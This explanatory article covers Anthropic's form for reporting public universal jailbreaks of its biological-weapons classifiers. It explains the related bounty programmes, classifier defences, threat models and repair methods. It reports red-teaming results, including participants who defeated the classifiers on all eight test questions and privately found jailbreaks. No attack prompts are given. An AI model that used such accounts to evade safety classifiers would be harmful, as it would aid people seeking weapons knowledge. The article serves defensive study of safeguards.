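# Anthropic's 2025 form for reporting public universal jailbreaks of its biological-weapons safeguards

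## What did Anthropic open in May 2025, and why?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, began accepting reports from outsiders of universal jailbreaks that were already public and could extract information about biological threats from its models. A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works consistently across many harmful questions, while an ordinary one may work on one question and fail on the next. On the same day Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4, with stronger protections than any earlier Claude model.

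In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited reports of universal jailbreaks "found on public platforms or forums, such as social media". It limited them to "ASL-3 uses of concern", which it explained as those that elicit information related to biological threats. The invitation was in the last paragraph of an update to a blog post about a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for finding and privately reporting flaws) that had just ended. Most of the update concerned a successor bounty on Claude Opus 4, open by invitation only. The last paragraph linked to a help page, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, which linked to a form. The only reason Anthropic gave there was that it wanted to "further advance AI safety". What it published that month about the new protections gives a fuller reason.

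### Why Claude Opus 4 came with stronger protections

The protections come from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's own policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. Anthropic first issued it in September 2023. The version in force on launch day, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was eight days old. (Anthropic has since replaced it, with a full rewrite in February 2026 and several revisions after that.)

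The policy sets the safeguards that a model must have at certain levels of capability. A model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deploy them. Anthropic must then apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which consists of security measures meant to prevent theft of the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and deployment measures meant to prevent misuse through the ordinary product. For deployment, Anthropic has to show, among other things, that it will identify and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. A reporting channel most obviously serves this requirement, because it helps Anthropic learn of jailbreaks it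 needs to fix.

Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but the policy requires it to act as though a model has passed a threshold unless it can show that the model falls sufficiently far below it. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 that it could not clearly rule out ASL-3 risks for Opus 4, and called its decision a "precautionary, provisional action". Opus 4 had done better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2, the baseline. Perrigo's launch-day article for TIME, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quoted the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan: "We're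 not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Perrigo also noted that the policy is voluntary and that Anthropic itself judges whether it complies.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, outside analysts Ho and Berg (2025) examined how eight AI companies test their models for biological risk. They concluded that the tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Models had reached the ceiling of most public benchmarks, companies disclosed little about their private tests, and hardly any of the testing covered hands-on laboratory skill or access to equipment. But Ho and Berg thought the tests made the risk plausible enough that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. The reporting form therefore addresses a danger that nobody had demonstrated but that Anthropic could not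 rule out.

### What the new safeguards block

The main addition on the deployment side was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. The method comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a research post published that February. Anthropic's researchers write a "constitution", a list of principles that defines allowed and disallowed classes of content. With Claude's help, they generate many artificial prompts and answers in each class, vary their language and style, and train the classifiers on them. Anthropic stated in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), one of two reports on the new safeguards, that the deployed classifiers would at first cover only biological weapons. That is presumably why the form has the same limit, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers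 chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In early tests with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against an unguarded Claude model and 4.4% against a guarded one, which used 23.7% more computing. Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past at least the first question, four got past all eight. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a truly universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the second of its two reports, estimated that each of the four had needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

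These figures do not carry over directly to Claude Opus 4. The classifiers Anthropic put into production were smaller than those in the public test and tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic warned that the live system might be less robust than the results implied. In its launch announcement, it wrote that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks, and it described a three-part approach: make the system harder to jailbreak, detect jailbreaks when they occur, and improve the defences in response. The form is part of the detection effort.

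### Why a public jailbreak is the main worry

Jailbreaks that anyone can find matter more to Anthropic than secret ones, even though secret ones sound more dangerous, because of what the company thinks a would-be attacker needs.

Anthropic consulted specialists from the consultancy Deloitte and from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and drew on an expert workshop that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had organised. It concluded that making a biological weapon is slow, skilled work that is prone to failure and has bottlenecks. A novice would need substantial guidance throughout, with dozens of queries over weeks, if not months, so one forbidden answer would be of little use. Anthropic therefore did not design the ASL-3 deployment measures to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts.

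An attacker who needs dozens of answers needs a jailbreak that works across the questions of concern and still leaves the model's answers detailed and accurate. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak". Some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the answers vague or wrong, and a novice would have difficulty spotting the errors. Anthropic acknowledged that universality and answer quality are both matters of degree, and a jailbreak helps an attacker more as either increases.

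In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic informally ranked seven routes to dangerous help by likelihood. It put first the use of a highly effective universal jailbreak that is already publicly known, meaning one that an internet search for terms like "jailbreak" readily turns up. Anthropic considered this route the most likely because, at the time, many such jailbreaks were widely known for most AI models without classifiers of this kind, so even a novice could pick a model and find a jailbreak with just a search.

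Anthropic thought the other routes less likely. An attacker could discover a jailbreak alone, but would have to do so well before the bounty hunters and the people who post jailbreaks publicly, which a novice is unlikely to manage. An attacker could buy one on a black market, but the seller would have to keep it from everyone who might reveal it to Anthropic, and the buyer would run an added risk of detection. The remaining routes were abusing an exemption meant for trusted customers, stealing the model's weights, using a copy that somebody else had stolen, and assembling help from innocent-looking questions. The case against discovering or buying a jailbreak depends on Anthropic hearing about jailbreaks soon after other people find them, because otherwise a secret one could stay useful for longer.

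The premise about time is the weakest part of the argument. A novice might get a complete plan from a model in one short session and carry it out over the following months without further help. Anthropic raised this possibility, said it could not be confident how likely it was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. If such cases are common, a jailbreak that works for only an afternoon could do real damage, and slow measures such as public reporting would help less. Outsiders cannot check the premise in any detail because Anthropic keeps its full threat models internal to avoid encouraging attempts.

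### The forecast of one day in five to ten

Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most about 36 to 73 days a year. It was comparing this with a world in which such jailbreaks were available every day, though the figure may seem high for a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons.

It published no calculation behind the figure. The reasons it gave were qualitative:

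- Such jailbreaks are hard to find. Intensive testing had turned up only a very small number, and all of them appeared to degrade the model's answers.
- Few people have cause to look for them, because the classifiers block so little, and users with a legitimate need for the blocked material can apply for an exemption.
- Anthropic believed that it would notice a public jailbreak, through its bounty, its threat-intelligence work and continued testing.
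- It believed that it could usually repair the classifiers quickly, often within one to ten days.
- Repairs against one family of jailbreaks tend to help against others, so the system should get stronger over time.

Anthropic added that on days when a jailbreak was available, the help it gave an attacker would probably be somewhat degraded. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's small trial of 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. Each had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a virus. One group of eight had only the internet, a second had a model without safeguards, and a third had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert tester's jailbreak. The second group did significantly better than the other two, and the third did no better than the first. However, the groups were small, and technical problems led Anthropic to give the third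 group an extra day. The trial tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that others would behave the same way. It also conceded that it is often unclear whether a mildly degraded jailbreak still counts as "highly effective", which makes the forecast harder to test.

The forecast share of days on which a public jailbreak is available depends on how often jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts, including the time before Anthropic finds out. Suppose, for illustration, that a new one appears every fifty days and stays usable for five. Jailbreaks are then available one day in ten. If Anthropic takes five days longer to hear about each one, the share doubles to one day in five, so slower detection alone spans the forecast's whole range. On this reasoning, the value of a tip from a stranger who saw a post on social media can be measured by how many days sooner Anthropic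 learns of the jailbreak.

### How Anthropic planned to notice jailbreaks

In the two reports, Anthropic described four ways to learn that someone had broken its safeguards. The first was the bounty. Anthropic wanted the bounty to bring in both public and new jailbreaks, and to give skilled testers a reason to report what they might otherwise sell or keep to themselves. The second was hiring threat-intelligence vendors, which search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on offer. The third was offline monitoring, in which heavier classifiers review conversations afterward. These catch more than real-time classifiers because they do not have to keep up with a live exchange, but they cannot interrupt one, and privacy and data-retention limits restrict what they can analyze. The fourth was red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system.

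The form is not on this list. Anthropic did not name it in either report or mention it in the launch announcement. The closest thing is an older ASL-2 baseline requirement for "vulnerability reporting channels", which Anthropic described as ways to report harmful outputs within the product, plus a bounty for universal jailbreaks. The form, which is on a help page and collects techniques from public forums, resembles that requirement but doesn't quite match it.

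The form fills a gap left by the four methods. Someone who comes across a jailbreak on social media may not be invited to the bounty or work for a threat-intelligence vendor, and offline monitoring can detect the technique only after someone has used it on Claude. Anthropic has not said that it opened the form for this reason, though the invitation's emphasis on public platforms is consistent with it. Anthropic argued that it met the ASL-3 standard without counting the form among its defences, so it made no commitment in either report about how it would run the form or measure the submissions.

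## What does the form accept, and what happens to a report?

On its help page in 2025, Anthropic told visitors they could submit universal jailbreaks for ASL-3 uses of concern "that you've identified". It described these as techniques that work consistently across "multiple harmful queries". Those two sentences and a thank-you are Anthropic's only published terms for the form. The page had nothing else of substance except a link to the form, which is on Google Forms.

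A version of the page dated 16 March 2026 has the same two sentences. Anthropic added a section below them for people who have found a security vulnerability (a flaw in the company's software or systems). The section refers them to Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy, which has its own reporting form. The addition probably reduces misdirected reports, because the page is titled "Public Vulnerability Reporting" and security researchers normally use "vulnerability" for such flaws.

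The page was still online in June 2026. In August a second help page, Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, included the same invitation. Both pages still used the label "ASL-3", although Anthropic now also uses CB-1 in its work on chemical and biological weapons. The older label should not confuse many readers, because Anthropic still explains it in brackets.

### Public jailbreaks, or any jailbreak?

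Anthropic's announcement asked for jailbreaks found on public platforms or forums, but the help page omits that condition. The page's phrase "that you've identified" could cover a jailbreak the reporter saw in someone else's post, or one the reporter devised and has told nobody about. Someone who reaches the page through a search engine would have no reason to think Anthropic wanted only public jailbreaks.

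Anthropic has not explained the difference. The form probably accepts both public and unpublished jailbreaks, though Anthropic seems to have opened it mainly for public ones. The announcement is probably the better guide to what Anthropic wanted to collect, since people with new discoveries could already apply to the paid bounty. But nothing on the page would discourage someone from submitting an unpublished jailbreak, and Anthropic would have little reason to turn one away.

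The announcement also uses "public" more broadly than the Safeguards Report, where Anthropic had in mind jailbreaks that are easy to find with an internet search. The announcement covers anything on a public platform, including a post on an obscure forum that only a handful of people have read and that an ordinary search would miss. A report may be most useful then, before novices have come across the technique.

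### What the page leaves out

The help page doesn't mention a reward, a reply time, confidentiality, credit or legal protection. The Google form may contain further terms, so Anthropic may still offer some of these.

Most of the missing terms appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, protect the reporter's name and contact details, and credit the reporter, with permission, in anything it publishes about the flaw. It also offers a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy. However, the policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and problems with the content of prompts and responses. Anthropic asks people to e-mail jailbreaks to its user-safety team, with enough detail to replicate them, and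 makes no separate promises about those e-mails.

Anthropic's public bounty for security flaws does not cover jailbreaks either. It runs on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive and pay for such reports. In the May 2026 terms, Anthropic made much the same promises and gave a different e-mail address for jailbreaks.

The lack of legal protection matters mostly to someone who wants to test a jailbreak before reporting it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass the guardrails in its products, such as by jailbreaking, without prior authorization. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of a violation, or limit, suspend or end their access. The policy explicitly exempts computer security research within the scope of an authorized bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy. The jailbreaking rule exempts only users with prior authorization, and Anthropic does not state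 on the help page that its invitation counts as authorization. A thorough test would also mean repeatedly asking Claude for dangerous biological information, which Anthropic's monitoring looks for.

A person who passes on a link to a public post does not run this risk, because they do not need to use Claude. The announcement suits them well, but the help page is harder for them to follow, since the natural way to establish that a technique works consistently across multiple harmful queries is to try it. Under the published rules, it is safer to send Anthropic the claim untested and say that it is untested.

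The one possible sanction for bad reports is that Anthropic may, after a warning, stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. This rule is on its second help page, which deals mainly with blocking and removing content, and it is unclear whether the rule covers jailbreak reports.

The form is also easy to overlook. In July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its voluntary commitments, listed the ways outsiders can report problems. The list contained the disclosure policy, the HackerOne bounties, the user-safety address (for jailbreaks, among other things) and informal contact with researchers, but not the form.

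### Four invented cases

Suppose somebody posts a technique on a forum and claims it gets Claude to answer many questions about biological weapons. This is the clearest case for the form because the technique is public, concerns biological threats, and is universal if the claim is true. The claim may well be false, or true only of models without the classifiers, but the reporter can leave both questions to Anthropic, since its help page does not name a model or set a standard of proof. If the technique worked only on ordinary biology questions of the kind a student might ask, it would fall outside the form's scope, because the answers would not be information related to biological threats.

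A jailbreak that gets an answer to only one forbidden question is "narrow" rather than universal, in the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the page for its paid bounty. The user-safety address is the better place to report it. The line between narrow and universal is hard to draw in practice, because Anthropic does not state how many queries count as "multiple", and a person who has seen a jailbreak work once cannot know whether it would work again. The help page has no fixed set of questions like the eight in the public test, because such questions are themselves sensitive.

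The form covers only biological threats, so it does not accept a technique for getting help with cyberattacks, however many questions the technique works on. Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. If a technique works in both fields, the reporter would have reason to use both channels.

The form also excludes leaks of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins, because they give nobody information about biological threats. When Anthropic described its cyber safeguards for Fable 5, it said that it does not try to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, and that it publishes these prompts itself. If somebody obtained the prompt by breaking into Anthropic's systems, the break-in would be a security flaw, and the Responsible Disclosure Policy would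 apply.

### How Anthropic decides what to fix

Anthropic has not published a procedure for handling reports submitted through the form. It has described how it handles discovered jailbreaks in general, and it presumably follows the same process for reports it can confirm.

In the Safeguards Report, Anthropic named four factors that affect which response it chooses and how soon it acts:

- whether the jailbreak is widely known
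- how good the jailbreak is, judged by how much of the model's ability it preserves and how universal it is
- the resources that each possible response would require
- the effect on legitimate users

Anthropic gave no weights or scores, so outsiders cannot predict how it would rank a particular report. A jailbreak spreading on social media would rank high on the first factor. To judge the second, Anthropic would have to test the technique, and a vague or second-hand description would probably slow the testing.

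For cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic has since drafted a more explicit scale, from 0 to 4. It combines scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining, but its overall rating is still zero if it gives attackers nothing they did not already have. The scale does not cover biological jailbreaks, but if Anthropic reasons similarly about them, it would not treat every widely shared post as urgent.

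Anthropic expected to take one to ten days to make repairs that adjust the classifiers without major changes to the rest of the system. If a more sophisticated attack exposed a fundamental weakness, Anthropic might need weeks to months to develop a new defence or change the system's design. Its companion report on activating ASL-3 gave a looser aim of "days to weeks" for reinforcing the classifiers, depending on the threat and other factors. Both reports date from the launch of Claude Opus 4, so they give expected repair times rather than actual ones.

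A report could also prompt action beyond fixing the jailbreak it describes. Anthropic committed to monitoring whether highly effective universal jailbreaks were publicly available. If it learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument that the safeguards are sufficient, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the RSP, is to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic gave extra layers of defence, more powerful classifiers and higher bounties as examples of possible measures, but did not commit to them.

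### How well quick repairs work

One of Anthropic's methods for quick repairs is "jailbreak proliferation". Anthropic uses a language model to generate many variations on examples of an attack, then trains a classifier on the variations so that it learns to block similar attacks as well as the original.

Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier exercise in which outside testers attacked a version of the classifiers. It split the prompts in half by date, trained a classifier on variations it generated from the earlier half, and measured how many of the later attacks still succeeded. The success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, because a defender can only train on attacks that have already happened.

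The new classifier also blocked more harmless material. On GPQA-bio, the biology part of a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the share of questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are much closer to the subject of biological weapons than most of what people ask Claude, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary users would be blocked. Still, the increase illustrates why the effect on legitimate users is one of the four factors. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce the problem by training on more examples of advanced but harmless biology.

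The result may not apply fully to jailbreaks reported through the form. The later attacks came from the same exercise as the earlier ones, so many of them probably resembled attacks in the training data. Anthropic reported that the method still helps against attacks unlike those in the training data, but less. The test started from thousands of prompts, while a person who reports a social media post may supply one example or only a description. The success rate counts individual prompts, so the few that still succeed could include a jailbreak that works across many questions. Anthropic also expected some sophisticated jailbreaks to get past this kind of defence entirely and require a different approach.

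Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but putting it into production could take days more. For attacks that this method can handle, noticing the jailbreak, confirming that it works and deploying the fix together probably take longer than creating and evaluating the classifier. A detailed report through the form could alert Anthropic sooner and make confirmation quicker.

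## How does the form relate to Anthropic's paid HackerOne bounties?

Anthropic was already paying invited outsiders to jailbreak its models when it opened the form, and it continued to do so afterward. The bounty and the form both cover universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats, but they differ in who can take part and what participants receive. The two overlap for jailbreaks that are already public, and Anthropic has not explained how.

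### How the bounty grew

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as CBRN weapons or cybersecurity. The program was invitation-only through HackerOne, and participants tested a safeguard system that Anthropic had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

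Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) made the usual argument that bounty programmes help companies learn of flaws they would have missed and give hackers a reason to report them instead of exploiting them. Axios also wrote that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. That was slightly too strong, since Anthropic already rewarded invited researchers for reporting safety issues in its released models.

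In the 2024 announcement, Anthropic also asked people outside its paid, invitation-only testing program to e-mail its user-safety team, without pay, if they noticed a safety problem. The 2025 form gave these unpaid reporters a dedicated place to submit biological jailbreaks.

HackerOne also partnered with Anthropic on the public challenge of February 2025, which used a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. In May 2025 Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000, for verified universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That round ended on 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme, which began with Claude Opus 4 and has continued with later models.

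The top reward in the continuing programme is uncertain because Anthropic has published three figures. The Safeguards Report of May 2025 gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, gives a maximum of $45,000, and the bounty's help page, dated 16 March 2026, gives $35,000. Anthropic may have raised the reward and then cut it within weeks, but it seems more likely that one of the two 2026 documents had an outdated figure. The reward may also have changed since, as Anthropic published a newer Risk Report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

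### What bounty participants agree to

Applicants to the bounty fill in a form. Those Anthropic accepts receive an invitation through HackerOne, sign a non-disclosure agreement and open an account with a HackerOne e-mail alias. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model, behind the same classifiers that ordinary users face. They may use this access only for authorized testing. Anthropic also occasionally runs separate rounds to test classifiers it has not launched.

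Anthropic said there were eight questions. Participants try to get informative answers past the classifiers, and an automated system assesses how informative they are. The reward rises with the detail and accuracy of the answers and with the number of questions the technique works on. On the help page, Anthropic says it is interested in universal jailbreaks, but the Risk Report says participants can also earn something for jailbreaks that are not universal, which encourages people to take part. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the programme averaged more than 100 active hackers a month.

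Anthropic can monitor bounty participants' attempts and train on them, so even a failed attack may be useful to it. With the form, Anthropic learns only what the reporter chooses to write.

The jailbreak bounty's non-disclosure agreement allows participants to say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose any jailbreak (even one that Anthropic has fixed), the test questions, or details of the classifiers and models. Anthropic promises in the terms of its separate bounty for security flaws never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organizations, but the jailbreak bounty's published terms have no such promise. A participant whose technique also worked on another company's model would apparently need Anthropic's consent before warning that company.

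The table compares the bounty with what Anthropic says on the form's help page. "None mentioned" means the help page has no information on that point.

| | Paid bounty | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | People whose application Anthropic accepts | Anyone; no conditions mentioned |
| What counts | Novel universal jailbreaks of the classifiers that reveal detailed information on biological threats; some lesser jailbreaks earn smaller sums | Universal jailbreaks that elicit information related to biological threats; no requirement of novelty |
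| Payment | Up to $26,000, $45,000 or $35,000, depending on the document | None mentioned |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | None mentioned |
| Free model access | Yes, for authorized testing only | None mentioned |
| Set test questions | Eight, which participants must keep secret | None mentioned |

Bounty participants must by contract keep the techniques they discover private, so the bounty should reduce the number of jailbreaks that become public. The form can collect those that become public anyway, and the people who report them remain free to tell other AI companies.

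### Would Anthropic pay for a public jailbreak?

The bounty's terms are unclear about whether publicly available jailbreaks qualify for a reward. The last of the programme's four stated aims is to encourage people to use "one central legitimate channel" for reporting such jailbreaks. But Anthropic offers the reward for each "novel" universal jailbreak and does not define "novel".

"Novel" could mean new to Anthropic, in which case a technique that had been on an obscure forum for a month would qualify if nobody had reported it. It could also mean new to the world, which would exclude anything already posted. Or it could mean that the submitter must have devised the technique. The first reading fits the stated aim best, but the other two are closer to what people usually mean by a novel discovery. They are also compatible with the aim, because Anthropic may just want people who would otherwise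 publish a jailbreak to bring it to the bounty first.

Anthropic's security bounty has clearer rules. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, requires submitters to declare that the work is rightfully their own, and normally does not pay for widely publicized flaws that have no patch or only a recent one. These rules do not govern the jailbreak bounty, but if Anthropic applies the same thinking to it, Anthropic would not pay someone for relaying a stranger's post.

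Most people who come across such a post are not in the programme, so they could not claim the reward. A participant could probably earn one by substantially reworking the public technique, but probably not by submitting it unchanged. For example, they might find that it works on three of the eight questions and rework it until it works on all eight. The result is arguably a new jailbreak, and Anthropic could pay for it even if it would have rejected the original. The participant could not be sure in advance, because Anthropic judges submissions at its "sole criteria and discretion".

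### Are second-hand reports worth paying for?

Anthropic mentions no reward for reports made through the form and has not said why. A possible explanation, based on its reasoning about the bounty, is that the two main purposes of the bounty payments hardly apply to second-hand reports.

One purpose of the paid bounties is to pay for skilled work. Anthropic calculated that if a high-quality universal jailbreak takes a skilled tester about 50 hours, a reward of $26,000 comes to $520 an hour. A reward of $35,000 would come to $700 an hour, and $45,000 to $900. These rates apply only to testers who succeed. A tester with a one-in-ten chance of finding such a jailbreak in 50 hours could expect $52 an hour from the $26,000 reward, plus any partial rewards. Passing on a link to a public jailbreak takes minutes. Ten minutes at $520 an hour is about $87, so payment for labour alone would be a token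 sum.

Anthropic also pays bounties to compete with other buyers. It recognized that the bounty might lose its effect if universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, and named higher rewards as a possible response. It has not said that this is why it later raised the maximum. A jailbreak on a public forum has little or no resale value because anyone can copy it for free, so Anthropic does not have to outbid anyone for it.

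Paying for reports might also encourage people to publish jailbreaks, since someone could post one under one name and report it under another. Many people may see the same post, and paying only the first to report it would encourage them to rush rather than check it. Anthropic would have to test every submission. In its security bounty, it already reserves the right to close unproven reports written by scanners or AI systems, which suggests that poor submissions are a burden there.

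The main argument for paying for these reports is that Anthropic could learn about jailbreaks sooner. If a jailbreak is spreading, a few days' warning could be worth far more to Anthropic than the minutes it takes somebody to send a link. Anthropic already buys this kind of information in bulk from threat-intelligence vendors. In February 2026, it also wrote that it had given less priority to offline monitoring because the results were not actionable enough, which makes it more dependent on its own testers and on people who report what they have found or seen.

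A small fixed payment for the first confirmed report of a public jailbreak that Anthropic did not know about would answer many of the objections. Few people would publish a technique for such a small sum, particularly if they could apply to the bounty and try for a five-figure reward instead. Anthropic's security bounty does something loosely similar, in that it may pay $100 for reports that lead Anthropic to update its documentation about a risk. But even small payments would attract more bad reports, and Anthropic may reasonably think that people who want to help will send a link without being paid.

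### Cyber jailbreaks and the severity scale

At the start of July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would launch a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has since opened it to security researchers who discover potential jailbreaks. Its announcement mentions no reward and no requirement that a technique be new. The programme uses the same platform as the biology bounty, but judging by the announcement, its terms are looser and closer to the form's.

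Anthropic published its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in the same announcement. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments can describe how serious a jailbreak is in the same terms. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Anthropic can raise the level that the scores produce, for example when no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

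A technique gets the full score for ease of obtaining if it is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publication can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity, but it probably lowers the chance of a reward under the biology bounty, which pays for discovery. If Anthropic thinks about biological jailbreaks in the same way, nobody has a financial reason to send some of the most urgent reports.

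Even a public jailbreak rates zero if it gives attackers nothing new, so ratings can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then would have rated as severe, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could. Today it would rate zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

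### Automated testers against human ones

Anthropic has also begun to automate the work it pays bounty participants to do. In a 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (a public list of its safety goals), Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system. It compared the system's results with those of the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026.

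The comparison paired each of the eight bounty questions with three generations of production classifiers, for 24 pairs in total. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic concluded that the system had met the test Anthropic set for it, which was to produce more substantial findings overall than the bounties.

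Anthropic gave this claim only a short paragraph and promised a fuller account later. It did not say how it scored the submissions, what the automated attacks cost, or how much access the system had to the classifiers. The 24 results are also not fully independent, because they come from the same eight questions. More importantly for universal jailbreaks, Anthropic compared the best result on each question separately, so an automated system could win on all eight by using a different technique for each. Anthropic did not say whether any single automated technique worked on all eight questions.

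If the result holds up, Anthropic has less need to pay people to search for weaknesses, but it would still have a reason to pay them to report a jailbreak they might otherwise sell or publish. The form would be less affected, because automated testing can show that a technique works but not that people are already sharing it on a forum. Better testing could still reduce the number of useful reports through the form if Anthropic fixes more weaknesses before anyone posts them.

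### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI runs a similar bounty for biological jailbreaks. On 9 July 2026, it turned its Bio Bug Bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and try to defeat a predefined biosafety challenge. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. The $50,000 reward is higher than any of the three figures Anthropic has published. However, it is difficult to say which company pays better for the same work without knowing how hard each test is.

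OpenAI also has a public bounty for AI safety problems, launched on 25 March (OpenAI, 2026). It covers, among other things, attacks that use hidden text to make an AI agent leak a user's data or take a harmful action. It excludes jailbreaks, and for some kinds of harm, including biological risk, OpenAI refers researchers to its private campaigns. Neither announcement mentions a way for the public to report a biological jailbreak that somebody else has posted, which is the case Anthropic's form most clearly covers.

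## What has come of the channel, and how was it received?

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it has received through the form, or an example of a jailbreak it learned of that way. Nobody outside the company appears to have described submitting a report either. Anthropic has, however, published whether it became aware of any public universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards by any route.

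### Public jailbreaks since May 2025

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreaks since it launched the upgraded classifiers and the bounty in May 2025. Its threat-intelligence work had not found any in private spaces either, but Anthropic admitted that this result was hard to interpret because the searchers may not have got into the places where such jailbreaks would be.

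By February, then, Anthropic had not learned through the form of any working universal jailbreak that was easy to find online. People may still have reported techniques that failed when Anthropic tried them, or that were posted where an ordinary search would miss them.

Anthropic did learn of jailbreaks privately, from bounty participants and external red-teamers. It had fixed all but the most recent one and was working on a fix for that. In limited testing, most of these jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse, sometimes substantially.

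The May 2025 forecast was that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, or about 28 to 55 days over the nine months to February. Anthropic knew of none in that period and concluded that such jailbreaks are rare. This is consistent with the forecast, but the forecast set only an upper limit, so a few short-lived public jailbreaks would have been consistent with it too.

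Anthropic wrote that the privately found jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", gave no figures, and promised to return to the subject in its next report. This matters because the forecast relied partly on repairs often taking one to ten days. If just one public jailbreak appeared each year and stayed usable for 40 days, a public jailbreak would be usable on more than one day in ten. Anthropic might fix a public jailbreak faster, since public availability is one factor in how it chooses to respond, but it has reported no public case that would test this.

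### How much "not aware of any" proves

The statement that Anthropic was not aware of any public universal jailbreaks is strong evidence that there were none only if Anthropic was likely to notice them. Suppose, for illustration, that five appeared during the period. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of noticing each, it would miss all five about 3% of the time. If the chance was 10%, it would miss all five about 59% of the time. Anthropic would report the same thing in either case. These figures assume that each miss is independent, but in practice a vendor that does not search in a particular language would miss every post in that language.

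Anthropic should have a fairly high chance of noticing the jailbreaks that worry it most, because they are by definition easy to find online and Anthropic can run the same searches as a novice. The finding is therefore more convincing for widely shared jailbreaks than for those on obscure forums. It is harder to tell which posts describe a jailbreak that works, because somebody has to test them.

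In the part of the February report about monitoring for public jailbreaks, Anthropic named two sources of information, the bounty and threat intelligence, but not the form. Bounty participants spend their time attacking the classifiers, so watching other people's posts presumably falls mainly to the threat-intelligence vendors.

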